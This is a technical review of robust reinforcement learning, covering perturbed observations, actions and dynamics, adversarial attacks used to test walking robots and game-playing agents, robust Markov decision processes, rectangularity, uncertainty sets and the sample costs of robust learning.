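# Robust reinforcement learning against perturbed states, actions and dynamics

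## What can be perturbed, and what robustness means for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward, and training gradually makes the actions that lead to high reward more frequent. Robust reinforcement learning deals with agents whose working conditions differ from their training conditions. The review *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Moos, Hansel and colleagues, 2022) defines robustness as the ability to cope with variation or uncertainty in the environment, and adds that designers pursue it against specific uncertainties. This qualification matters because a controller that keeps a robot upright under hard pushes may still let it fall when a sensor drifts by a few degrees.

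### The basic model

The standard description of the agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent's policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The discounted return of one run is

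$$G=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_t),$$

so that with $\gamma=0.99$ a reward one hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and the action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent begins with action $a$. Training usually maximizes the discounted sum, while the scores in published tables are normally plain sums over one episode.

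In deep reinforcement learning a neural network represents the policy or the action values. Three training algorithms recur in this literature, and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2020) uses all three. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate $Q$ and pick the action with the highest estimate, which suits games with few possible moves. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains one network to output a continuous action, such as a motor torque, and another to estimate how good that action is. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the action probabilities directly, in small steps, toward actions that did better than expected.

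### Where error enters: a walking robot

Engineers usually train walking robots in a simulator because learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) equate this with months of continuous operation, during which a real robot would fall and wear down. The resulting policy reads joint angles, body tilt and speeds, and typically outputs a target position for each motor (*Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, 2026). On the real robot, this process can go wrong in three places.

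The sensor reading may be wrong. A simulator can supply the exact tilt of the body, but a real robot has to estimate it from joint encoders and inertial sensors, and the estimate is subject to drift, delay and occasional dropouts. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared such estimates with motion-capture measurements as a four-legged robot crossed a flat indoor floor, and found errors that peaked at almost 3 degrees. These errors do not themselves change the robot's tilt, but they cause the policy to respond to the wrong posture.

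The robot may execute the command wrongly. Many simulators treat a motor as a perfect source of torque, but real motors have voltage, current and heat limits, and their electrical dynamics smooth out sudden commands. According to Bao and colleagues, a policy trained without this lag tends to be too aggressive or badly timed. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) gives actuator dynamics and communication delays as the main reasons simulator-trained policies fail to transfer to real robots.

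The physics may also differ from the model: the robot may be heavier, the floor more slippery or the ground softer. Policies trained only on rigid, flat surfaces fail on carpet and grass. External forces, such as a shove, also belong in this category, although Moos and colleagues treat them separately.

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark for comparing robust agents, put the three channels into a single loop. At each step the true state $s_t$ passes through an observation disruptor, the chosen action passes through an action disruptor, and the environment itself may follow transition probabilities $P$ that differ from the nominal $P^0$:

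$$\tilde s_t=D_s(s_t),\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s_t),\qquad \tilde a_t=D_a(a_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,\tilde a_t).$$

Their framework also allows corrupted rewards, which matter mostly while the agent is still learning.

The division into perturbed observations, actions and dynamics is partly a modelling choice, since a slow motor can count as a wrong action or as different physics. The three do differ in how much damage they permit. A wrong observation can only make the agent act as it would have in some nearby state, so Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, treat an observation attack as a change of policy, from $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ to $\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)$. A wrong action can produce any outcome that some available command would have produced, while altered physics can produce outcomes that no command could. The term "robust reinforcement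 learning" covers all three, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing robustness to perturbed observations with robustness to altered transition probabilities.

When a policy fails on a real robot, it is not always clear whether the cause lies in the states, the actions or the dynamics. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) reports that a simulator-trained policy for the humanoid robot Digit consistently fell when told to walk backwards. The researchers wanted to correct the simulator with data from the hardware, but an unstable robot can fall in many different ways, and the recordings did not capture the states in which the simulator and the robot behaved differently.

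### The worst case and the average

Most of the methods in this field start from one objective, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;J(\pi,\delta).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $J(\pi,\delta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under perturbation $\delta$. The formula scores each policy by its lowest expected return over all perturbations in $\Delta$, then selects the policy with the highest score. A perturbation can be a fixed change, such as less friction, or a rule for choosing a new disturbance at every step. Whatever picks $\delta$ is called the adversary, even when it only represents modelling error and there is no real attacker.

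The main alternative is to maximize the average, $\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim D}[J(\pi,\delta)]$, where $D$ is a probability distribution over perturbations. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that dynamics randomization does this by training an agent across simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters.

Maximizing average return and maximizing worst-case return can lead to different policies. Suppose a robot has a fast gait that earns 1,000 on dry floors and 100 on ice, and a careful gait that earns 700 and 600. If one floor in ten is icy, the fast gait has the higher average, 910 against 690, but the careful gait has the higher worst case, 600 against 100. Distributionally robust optimization is an intermediate objective in which an adversary chooses the probability of ice within stated limits. In this example, the careful gait is better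 under that objective if the limits allow a probability above 37.5 percent.

The mathematics does not determine whether an agent should be designed for the worst case or the average. Moos and colleagues describe worst-case designs as conservative because such designs ignore how likely each perturbation is. However, an agent that performs well on average can still fail disastrously in rare cases.

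Researchers can also seldom compute the inner minimum for a neural network in a realistic task. Instead, they run the strongest attack they have and report the return that the agent still earns. This return is an upper bound on the true worst-case return, so a better attack could lower it.

### What a claim of robustness has to state

A claim that a policy is robust means little without a threat model, which must specify what the adversary may perturb and the perturbation budget. For observations, the budget is usually $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed to any single observed number at each step. Other budgets cap the total perturbation over a period of time or limit how quickly it may change. Shi and colleagues limited the rate of change and also penalized abrupt attacks, because an adversary trained without such a penalty flipped between extremes in a way that real sensor errors do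 not.

The size of the perturbation budget can determine whether a controller appears robust. In tests on a controller that had served in an underground robotics competition, false tilt readings of up to 3 degrees, combined with badly chosen walking commands, destabilized the robot both in simulation and on hardware. The attack failed in both when it was scaled down to 2 degrees. Real sensor errors on flat floors reach nearly 3 degrees. A budget can also be too large for a useful test, as with a force of 10,000 newtons on a 50-kilogram robot. Attack strength matters in training too. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that overly strong attacks can make a task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from, while weak ones produce little robustness.

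Robustness also depends on how perturbations combine. Within the limits that Shi and colleagues set, an adversary could not topple the competition controller with false readings, commands or external forces alone, but could with any two together.

Researchers should also specify when the disturbance can change, since an adversary that resets the friction at every step is stronger than one that fixes it once per episode. Rectangularity, the assumption that the adversary may choose separately in each state, shapes much of the theory in the next section. Researchers should also report whether the agent encountered the disturbance during training. Gu and colleagues added random noise to the observations and actions of standard agents on a simulated running task, and performance fell fastest when the noise appeared only after training.

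Adversaries also differ in what they know. A white-box adversary has the policy's network and can calculate which small change would alter its output most. A black-box adversary has no such access, and a gray-box adversary has partial access. White-box adversaries differ in their access to the environment. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker that has the policy but no model of the environment, while some attackers also have a copy of the environment in which to try out moves. When the adversary only represents modelling error, assuming it knows a lot is a way of being cautious.

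The adversary's goal can also matter. When Shi and colleagues rewarded an adversary only for lowering the walking agent's reward, the agent walked poorly but never fell, because a fall scored zero while bad walking kept accumulating penalties. They had to reward the adversary directly for making the agent unstable.

Random testing is a poor substitute for adversarial testing. The same team ran four standard push tests on a simpler controller in simulation, with forces of up to 100 newtons per axis, and saw no failures in 1,000 trials. A learned adversary with the same force range toppled the robot every time. The team also gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each at the joystick, and three made the robot fall.

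### Why planning ahead does more harm

An agent's actions affect later states, and an adversary can exploit that. For example, suppose a robot must choose between a narrow bridge and a detour. The detour earns 6. On the bridge, a straight step earns 10 and a misstep loses 10. The policy takes the bridge with probability 0.6, and once there it steps straight with probability 0.9, so the expected return is 8 on the bridge and 7.2 overall. Suppose also that an adversary can shift either probability, or both, by up to 0.4.

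A step-by-step adversary makes the better action less likely in every state. At the fork, the better action is to take the bridge, so the probability of taking it drops to 0.2. On the bridge, the probability of a straight step drops to 0.5, which makes the bridge worth 0. The expected return is $0.2\times0+0.8\times6=4.8$.

A planning adversary works backwards from the end, with the same budget at each step. Since it can make the bridge worthless, it raises the probability that the robot chooses the bridge at the fork to 1, and the expected return is 0. Attacks that only suppress the best action miss this strategy, because it pushes the robot toward the action that looked best. The numbers are illustrative, but the structure comes from Sun and colleagues, who use it to prove that only suppressing the best action is not always the strongest attack.

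*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) tests two attacks that alter the commands of a PPO agent landing a simulated spacecraft. One attack optimizes each step separately, with the same perturbation budget at every step. The other plans over a short window and can divide the same total budget unevenly across the steps. With a small budget, only the planning attack lowered the agent's return. In one episode, the craft touched down, rose again and hovered until time ran out, burning fuel. The gap between the attacks narrowed at large budgets because both did nearly all the damage possible.

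Planning helps an attacker only if the search for a plan succeeds. Sun and colleagues tested one attack on the Atari game Pong that learned by trial and error how to change every pixel. In principle this method can find the strongest adversary, but it lowered the agent's score only from 21 to 20. Their own attack learned only which action to steer the agent toward, and a separate calculation chose the pixel changes. With the same number of training steps, it lowered the score to −21, the minimum.

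### The usual test beds and how to read their scores

Most of the numbers in later sections come from two families of tasks. One is a set of locomotion tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where the agent has to move a simple body forward. Hopper has one leg, Walker has two, HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner, and Ant has four legs. The agent observes a list of numbers, such as joint angles and velocities, and outputs continuous motor commands. The reward is mainly for forward speed, minus a penalty for effort, and some tasks add a bonus for staying upright. Scores can be negative, for instance when an agent runs backwards.

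The table gives average returns that Sun and colleagues measured for PPO agents without robust training. The adversary perturbs only the observations. The last column shows the lowest return across the attacks they tried.

| Task | Observed numbers | Budget $\epsilon$ | Nominal return | Return under random noise | Worst attacked return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 160 |
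| Walker | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −2,580 |

Comparing returns within a row is much more meaningful than comparing them down a column, because 3,000 is close to normal for Hopper but less than half of normal for HalfCheetah. Random noise can be a misleading test of robustness. In the Ant row, it reduces the agent's return by 7 percent, while the strongest attack with the same budget removes all of it.

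Atari games are the other family. The agent sees screen images and chooses from at most 18 joystick actions, and the return is normally the game score. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, and a trained agent in RoadRunner scores about 46,000. The budgets look small because researchers rescale pixel brightness to between 0 and 1. The Pong attack above used $\epsilon=0.0002$, about a twentieth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. A perturbation that small could not appear on a real screen, so it tests the network's sensitivity to its input more than it models a plausible attack on a camera. Tests of robustly trained agents use budgets up to $3/255$, or three brightness levels.

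In the MuJoCo results of Sun and colleagues, the figure after the ± sign is the spread over 50 episodes of one trained agent, attacked by the strongest of 50 trained adversaries. It measures how much that agent's episodes vary, but doesn't show how a second agent, trained the same way from a different random start, would have performed.

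## Planning against the worst-case dynamics: robust Markov decision processes

A robust MDP applies the worst-case objective to the transition probabilities alone. The agent observes its state correctly and knows the rewards, but knows only that the true transition model $P$ lies in an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$. It looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return under the worst model in that set. Some action errors also fit this framework, because a wrongly executed command changes the probabilities of the next state.

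Satia and Lave studied such problems in 1973, but most of the theory is more recent. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) worked out the case in which the adversary chooses transitions separately for each state and action. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) extended the theory to adversaries whose choices for different actions in the same state are linked. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (November 2026), cover these results and newer ones.

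Engineers usually build the uncertainty set from data by recording transitions, estimating the nominal model from their frequencies, and including every model within some distance of that estimate. If a set built this way contains the true model with probability 95 percent, the robust policy earns at least its computed worst-case return with at least that probability. The next section, on learning from samples, discusses how much data this takes.

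### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP, the value of a state is the value of its best action, which is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation, and solving it backwards from future values to present ones is dynamic programming. The robust version adds a minimum over the allowed transition probabilities:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\bigr].$$

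Here $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ is the set of next-state distributions the adversary can choose after action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a,s')$ is a reward that may depend on the next state.

Suppose action A leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a state worth 0, while action B gives 7.5 for certain. Ignoring discounting, A is worth 8 under the nominal model, so an ordinary planner picks A. If the adversary can move 0.1 of probability from the good outcome to the bad one, A is worth only 7 in the worst case, so a robust planner picks B. The robust planner prefers B whenever the adversary can move more than 0.05. Compared with A, B's expected return is 0.5 lower if the nominal model is right and 0.5 higher if the worst-case model is right.

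The right-hand side of the equation defines the robust Bellman operator, which turns one guess about the state values into another. Value iteration starts from any guess and applies the operator repeatedly. It converges because the operator is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together:

1. Suppose two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state.
2. For a fixed action and a fixed next-state distribution, the expected next-state values also differ by at most $d$, since an average cannot differ by more than its parts do. Discounting reduces this to $\gamma d$.
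3. The adversary takes the minimum over distributions. If every number in one list is within $\gamma d$ of its counterpart in another, the two minima are within $\gamma d$ of each other.
4. The same holds when the agent takes the maximum over actions.

The operator therefore has exactly one fixed point, and each sweep over the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, 459 sweeps cut the error at least a hundredfold. The values have to be accurate because small errors in them can cause a much larger loss of return. If the estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of the fixed point, the resulting policy is only guaranteed to be within $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the best, or $198\varepsilon$ when $\gamma=0.99$.

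The contraction argument does not depend on rectangularity. Rectangularity is needed to show that the fixed point is the return the agent can actually guarantee. The equation finds a separate worst distribution for every state and action, and these distributions may not belong together in any single model in $\mathcal P$. An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if it is a product,

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P_{s,a},$$

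so that any combination of individually allowed distributions is also an allowed model. The separate minima then form one model in the set. The policy that solves the equation is optimal against that model, and the model is the worst one for that policy, so neither side can improve by changing its choice. Without the product structure, the equation can describe an adversary stronger than any model in the set.

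The equation also shows why the agent doesn't need to randomize in the (s,a)-rectangular case. Each action has its own worst-case value, so the agent can take the action with the highest one. This gives a single deterministic policy that is best from every starting state.

### Linking the actions within a state

An (s,a)-rectangular adversary can make every action as bad as its individual limit allows, all at the same time. Under the weaker assumption of s-rectangularity, the adversary still chooses separately in each state, but its choices for the different actions in a state may be linked. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, study sets of the form

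$$\sum_{a} d_a(p_{s,a},\bar p_{s,a})\le\kappa,$$

where $\bar p_{s,a}$ is the nominal distribution, $d_a$ measures the deviation from it, and $\kappa$ is a budget that all actions in the state share. They note that the restriction makes the model less conservative and typically leads to better policies, for example when the set comes from data.

Randomizing can help the agent when the adversary's budget is shared across actions. Suppose that actions C and D each lead to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a state worth 0, and that the adversary can shift a total of 0.1 of probability. If the agent always picks the same action, the adversary uses the whole budget on that action and the agent gets 7 on average. If the agent chooses by tossing a coin, it gets 7.5 on average, whether the adversary uses the budget on one action or splits it between both. With a separate budget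 of 0.1 for each action, the adversary could lower both probabilities to 0.7, so the agent would average 7 with or without randomizing.

Treating the problem as a game also explains the difference. In the (s,a)-rectangular case, the adversary in effect moves after seeing the agent's action, so the agent gains nothing by being unpredictable. In the s-rectangular case, the two move at the same time, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses. Grand-Clément also shows that the agent needs to randomize over at most one more action than the number of independent ways in which the transitions out of a state can vary. Randomization can still be awkward in practice. For example, a doctor may find it hard to explain why a random number decided a patient's treatment. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) points out that deterministic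 policies are also optimal for some s-rectangular sets, but only under additional conditions.

The weaker assumption also makes each Bellman update harder to compute, since the actions no longer have separate worst-case values. Wiesemann and colleagues solved this problem with general-purpose optimization software, which is practical mainly for small problems. Ho and colleagues break it into simpler problems, each of which finds the smallest deviation that lowers one action's value to a given level. In the example, lowering C and D to 7.5 takes a deviation of 0.05 for each action, which uses up the budget exactly, so the value of the state is 7.5. Ho and colleagues report that their algorithms run several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers, and are often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP. This removes much of the computational reason for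 preferring (s,a)-rectangular sets, at least for the distance measures their algorithms cover.

### What fails without rectangularity

Many real uncertainties affect several states at once. Suppose the unknown probability $p$ of rain affects the rewards in two states. In the field, the agent earns 1 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected reward is $1-p$. At the reservoir, the agent can do nothing and earn 0, or bet on rain, which earns 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it does not, for an expected reward of $2p-1$. The adversary may choose any $p$ between 0 and 1, but it must use the same $p$ in both states.

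An agent that certainly starts at the reservoir should not bet, because the adversary would choose $p=0$. Now suppose that a coin toss decides where the agent starts. If it never bets, its expected reward is $(1-p)/2$, which falls to 0 when $p=1$. If it bets half the time whenever it finds itself at the reservoir, its expected reward is

$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14$$

whatever the value of $p$. The bet works as insurance against rain in the field. However, the same policy can lose 0.5 on average if the agent always starts at the reservoir. No single policy is best for both starting conditions.

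This example simplifies one from Grand-Clément, who also shows that the problem is general. Among compact convex uncertainty sets (closed, bounded sets that include every mixture of their members), the s-rectangular ones are exactly those that guarantee a policy best for all starting distributions, whatever the rewards and discount factor. They are also exactly those for which the robust Bellman equation always gives the correct optimal return. A designer who wants a set that is not s-rectangular therefore has to limit the rewards or give up these guarantees.

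Without rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed policy can be intractable. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the problem is strongly NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, even convex ones. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems widely considered intractable at scale. Grand-Clément adapts a proof from Goh and colleagues that uses one NP-hard problem, finding a round trip through a network of one-way roads that visits every city exactly once.

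In this proof the agent makes no choices. It travels between cities and earns 1 each time it is in its home city. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road and tries to keep the agent away from home. The probabilities of the roads leading into each city must also add up to 1, which links the adversary's choices in different cities. With $n$ cities, the adversary can push the return down to $1/(1-\gamma^{n})$ if and only if a complete round trip exists. A fast algorithm for computing the worst-case return would therefore also solve the round-trip problem quickly.

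### Total variation, KL and Wasserstein sets

Rectangularity determines how the adversary's choices in different states combine. The designer must also choose which distributions to allow in each state, usually by setting a maximum distance from the nominal distribution. Common measures of this distance are total variation, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and the Wasserstein distance.

Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The KL divergence,

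$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{\bar p(s')},$$

depends on the ratios between new and nominal probabilities. The Wasserstein distance, in its simplest form, multiplies each bit of moved probability by how far it travels, so the designer must first define a distance between states.

The choice matters most for outcomes that are impossible under the nominal model. Take action A again, with an 80 percent chance of a state worth 10 and a 20 percent chance of one worth 0, and set the three budgets so that the adversary can lower the action's value to 7. Then add a third outcome, a wrecked robot worth −100, with nominal probability zero. For the Wasserstein set, the two ordinary outcomes are a distance of 1 apart, and the wreck is a distance of 5 from each.

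| Set | Budget | Worst value without the wreck | Worst value with the wreck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 7 | −3 |
| KL divergence | 0.028 | 7 | 7 |
| Wasserstein | 0.1 | 7 | 5.8 |

The total variation adversary moves 0.1 of probability from the best outcome to the wreck, even if that transition is physically impossible. The KL adversary cannot give the wreck any probability, because the divergence would be infinite. The Wasserstein adversary can move probability to the wreck, but only 0.02 because of the distance.

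A KL set therefore protects poorly against an important kind of failure that the simulator leaves out. It does protect against failures that the simulator makes too rare. With the budget in the table, the adversary could raise a nominal probability of 0.001 about fifteenfold. A total variation set covers the missing failure, but it can make the agent plan for absurd events. A Wasserstein set can avoid both problems if the distance between states reflects which errors are plausible.

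### A fixed worst model or a changing one

In a rectangular robust MDP, an adversary that can change the model at every step often lowers the agent's return no further than one that must fix the model in advance. If the agent uses the same action probabilities whenever it visits a state, the adversary faces an MDP in which its actions are transition distributions and its reward is the agent's loss. An MDP always has an optimal policy that makes the same choice on every visit to a state, so the adversary gains nothing by changing the model between visits. For compact convex s-rectangular sets, the fixed and changing versions of the problem have the same optimal return, and the same policy achieves it in both.

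The two versions can give different results if the set is not convex. Suppose one of two actions leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, after which the agent returns to the start and chooses again. The adversary decides which action is the good one. If this decision is permanent, the agent can guess once, see the result and choose correctly from then on. With $\gamma=0.9$, this gives an expected return of 4.29, compared with 2.37 for tossing a coin every time. If the adversary can swap the actions before each choice, past results don't help and the agent should keep tossing the coin. Making the set convex has the same effect, because it adds a model in which each action succeeds half the time, whatever happened before.

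Coupling between states can also make the two versions differ, this time because the adversary gains by changing its choice. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, there are two states, and an agent with only one action earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. The adversary chooses a single probability that the next state is the first one, whichever state the agent is in. An adversary that can change this probability over time can alternate between 0 and 1, so that the agent moves every time and earns nothing. With $\gamma=0.9$, the worst fixed probability still leaves the agent about 5 out of a possible 10.

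Distributionally robust MDPs treat the transition model as random. The adversary chooses a probability distribution over models, and each step uses a new model drawn from it, which the agent does not see, so only the average model matters. If half of the models give an action a 90 percent chance of success and the other half give it 50 percent, the agent faces a 70 percent chance each time. When the adversary chooses separately for each state and the possible averages form a compact convex set, the problem reduces to an ordinary s-rectangular robust MDP and the same algorithms solve it. This includes the case where the adversary's distribution must stay within a given Wasserstein distance of an estimated one.

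The reduction works only if a new model is drawn at every step. If one model is drawn at the start and kept, the agent can learn about it from experience, so the average model no longer contains all the information the agent needs. Finding the best policy is then NP-hard, even with only two possible models whose probabilities the agent knows.

### Are rectangular sets too pessimistic?

The main objection to rectangular sets is that they let the adversary choose the worst dynamics for each state separately, even when those choices can't occur together. In the rain example, a rectangular adversary could make it rain in the field while keeping the reservoir dry, although both have the same weather. The return that the agent can guarantee after the coin toss would then drop from 0.25 to 0. Similarly, if a robot carries an unknown payload, a rectangular adversary can give the payload whichever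 weight is worst in each state, although its real weight is the same in all of them.

The objection also has a statistical side. Suppose that a planner estimates the transitions in ten states from independent data, and that each estimate has a 5 percent chance of being off by the full allowed amount in the harmful direction. The chance that all ten are this wrong is about one in ten trillion, yet a rectangular planner prepares for this case.

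S-rectangular sets, which share a budget among actions, answer only part of the objection, because the adversary still gets a full budget in every state. The "Lightning does not strike twice" model instead caps the number of states in which the transitions may depart from the nominal model. Consider a job with ten steps that each succeed with probability 0.9, where the adversary can lower a step's probability to 0.8. The job succeeds 35 percent of the time under the nominal model, 28 percent if the adversary can interfere with only two steps, and 11 percent if it can interfere with all ten. Grand-Clément includes this model among the non-rectangular ones that stay tractable under additional assumptions.

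Factor models link the states through common causes. They write each transition distribution as a mixture of a few factors,

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{s,a}(i)\,w^{i}(s'),$$

with known weights $u_{s,a}(i)$ and uncertain distributions $w^i$. For a walking robot, the factors might stand for ice, gravel and carpet. Once the adversary has decided how ice behaves, that decision applies wherever there is ice. In experiments in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), an earlier paper on factor models, the robust policies for a factor set and for an s-rectangular set with the same uncertainty budget did about equally well under the nominal model. Tests under other models suggested that the factor set was the less conservative of the two.

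Later theory weakens this reply. Grand-Clément shows that if rewards do not depend on the next state, a factor set gives the same worst-case returns as the larger (s,a)-rectangular set in which the factors are chosen independently for each state and action. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) likewise solves factor models through this larger set. The two sets give the same returns because the worst behavior of ice is whatever leads to the lowest average next-state value, and this is the same wherever the ice is. The adversary never has to compromise between states, so linking them does not restrain it. A factor set can therefore be less conservative than some other rectangular set only if it allows a narrower range of transitions in the individual states.

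When rewards depend on the next state, the coupling can limit the adversary and so reduce pessimism. The rain example is a factor model of this kind, with the weather as its only factor. But evaluating a policy is then NP-hard in general, even with a single factor. Grand-Clément found the proof of this with the help of ChatGPT. Factor models are easy to solve when rewards don't depend on the next state, but in that case the coupling does nothing to reduce pessimism.

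## Learning robust policies when the dynamics are unknown

The planning methods above assume that the uncertainty set is known. A learning agent has only samples from one model, usually a simulator, but its objective is to perform well in the worst model near it. In the earlier example, action A leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a state worth 0. An agent that tries A a thousand times in the simulator sees about 800 successes. It gets no samples from the model in which A succeeds only 70 percent of the time, although that model may determine A's robust value. The agent also can't try every nearby model, because there are infinitely many.

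### Estimating the worst case from ordinary samples

Duality, a standard technique in optimization, replaces the search over models with a search over a single number. For a KL set with budget $\delta$ around the nominal next-state distribution $p$, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, use the identity

$$\min_{q:\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_{q}[V]\;=\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\Bigl\{-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[e^{-V/\lambda}\bigr]-\lambda\delta\Bigr\}.$$

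The only average on the right is under $p$, so samples from the simulator are enough to estimate it.

The formula comes from replacing the adversary's budget with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of KL divergence. The adversary then does best by multiplying the probability of each next state by $e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1, which moves probability toward low-value states. Maximizing over $\lambda$ finds the penalty at which the adversary uses exactly its budget. For action A and a budget of 0.028, $\lambda$ is about 18.6. The probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.47 and 0.2, or 0.7 and 0.3 after rescaling, which gives the robust value of 7.

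Total variation sets have a similar formula. For a radius $\sigma$, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, write the worst-case value as

$$\max_{\alpha}\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[\min(V,\alpha)\bigr]-\sigma\bigl(\alpha-\min_{s'}V(s')\bigr)\Bigr\},$$

where $\alpha$ lies between the lowest and highest state values. With $\sigma=0.1$, the best $\alpha$ for action A is 10, and the result is $8-0.1\times10=7$. The minimum runs over all states, including ones that A never leads to in the simulator. The KL formula contains no such term, which is why a KL set ignores failures that the simulator leaves out.

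### Robust value iteration and robust Q-learning

The simplest learning algorithm estimates the nominal model and then plans robustly around it. It needs a generative model, meaning a simulator that can produce a next state for any chosen state and action:

1. Draw $N$ next states for every state-action pair.
2. Use their frequencies as the estimated nominal model $\hat p$.
3. Set all action values $Q(s,a)$ to zero.
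4. For each pair, compute the worst-case next-state value around $\hat p$ by solving the one-variable problem, multiply it by $\gamma$, and add the reward. The result is the new $Q(s,a)$.
5. Set each $V(s)$ to the highest action value in that state, and repeat step 4 until the values settle.
6. In each state, choose the action with the highest value.

The contraction argument from the previous section also applies to the estimated model, so the iteration converges. The remaining error comes from the samples. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021) shows that the estimated optimal value approaches the true one at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, so halving the error takes about four times as much data.

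Q-learning avoids storing a model. After each transition, it moves $Q(s,a)$ a little toward the reward plus the discounted value of the observed next state. Over many transitions the random errors average out. The robust version is harder because its target isn't a plain average. The KL formula, applied to a single observed next state, returns that state's value. Averaging these values over many tries of action A gives 8, which is the ordinary, non-robust value.

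A similar problem affects sets based on the chi-square divergence, which averages the squared relative changes in probability. The worst-case value over such a set involves a standard deviation. Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025) point out in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* that one transition cannot give an unbiased estimate of the square root in this term. They rewrite the target as an optimization problem and prove an error bound for learning from one continuous run.

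*Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) introduced robust versions of Q-learning and two related algorithms. According to *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023), the first Q-learning algorithm for distributionally robust problems had infinite sample complexity for any fixed accuracy. *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for a simulator that can restart anywhere by updating several running estimates at different speeds, but proved only that the method converges eventually. Model-free methods still tend to have worse guarantees than the six-step procedure above.

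### How many samples robustness costs

An ordinary learner with a generative model needs on the order of

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1. A robust learner has to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case return. The table compares the two for $\gamma=0.99$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

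| Uncertainty set | Samples compared with ordinary learning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | One tenth | Shi, Li and colleagues |
| Chi-square, radius about 1 | 100 times | Shi, Li and colleagues |
| KL, radius below 0.0001 and below the smallest nonzero transition probability | The same | Wang and colleagues |
| KL, radius about 1 | At least 100 times | Wang and colleagues |

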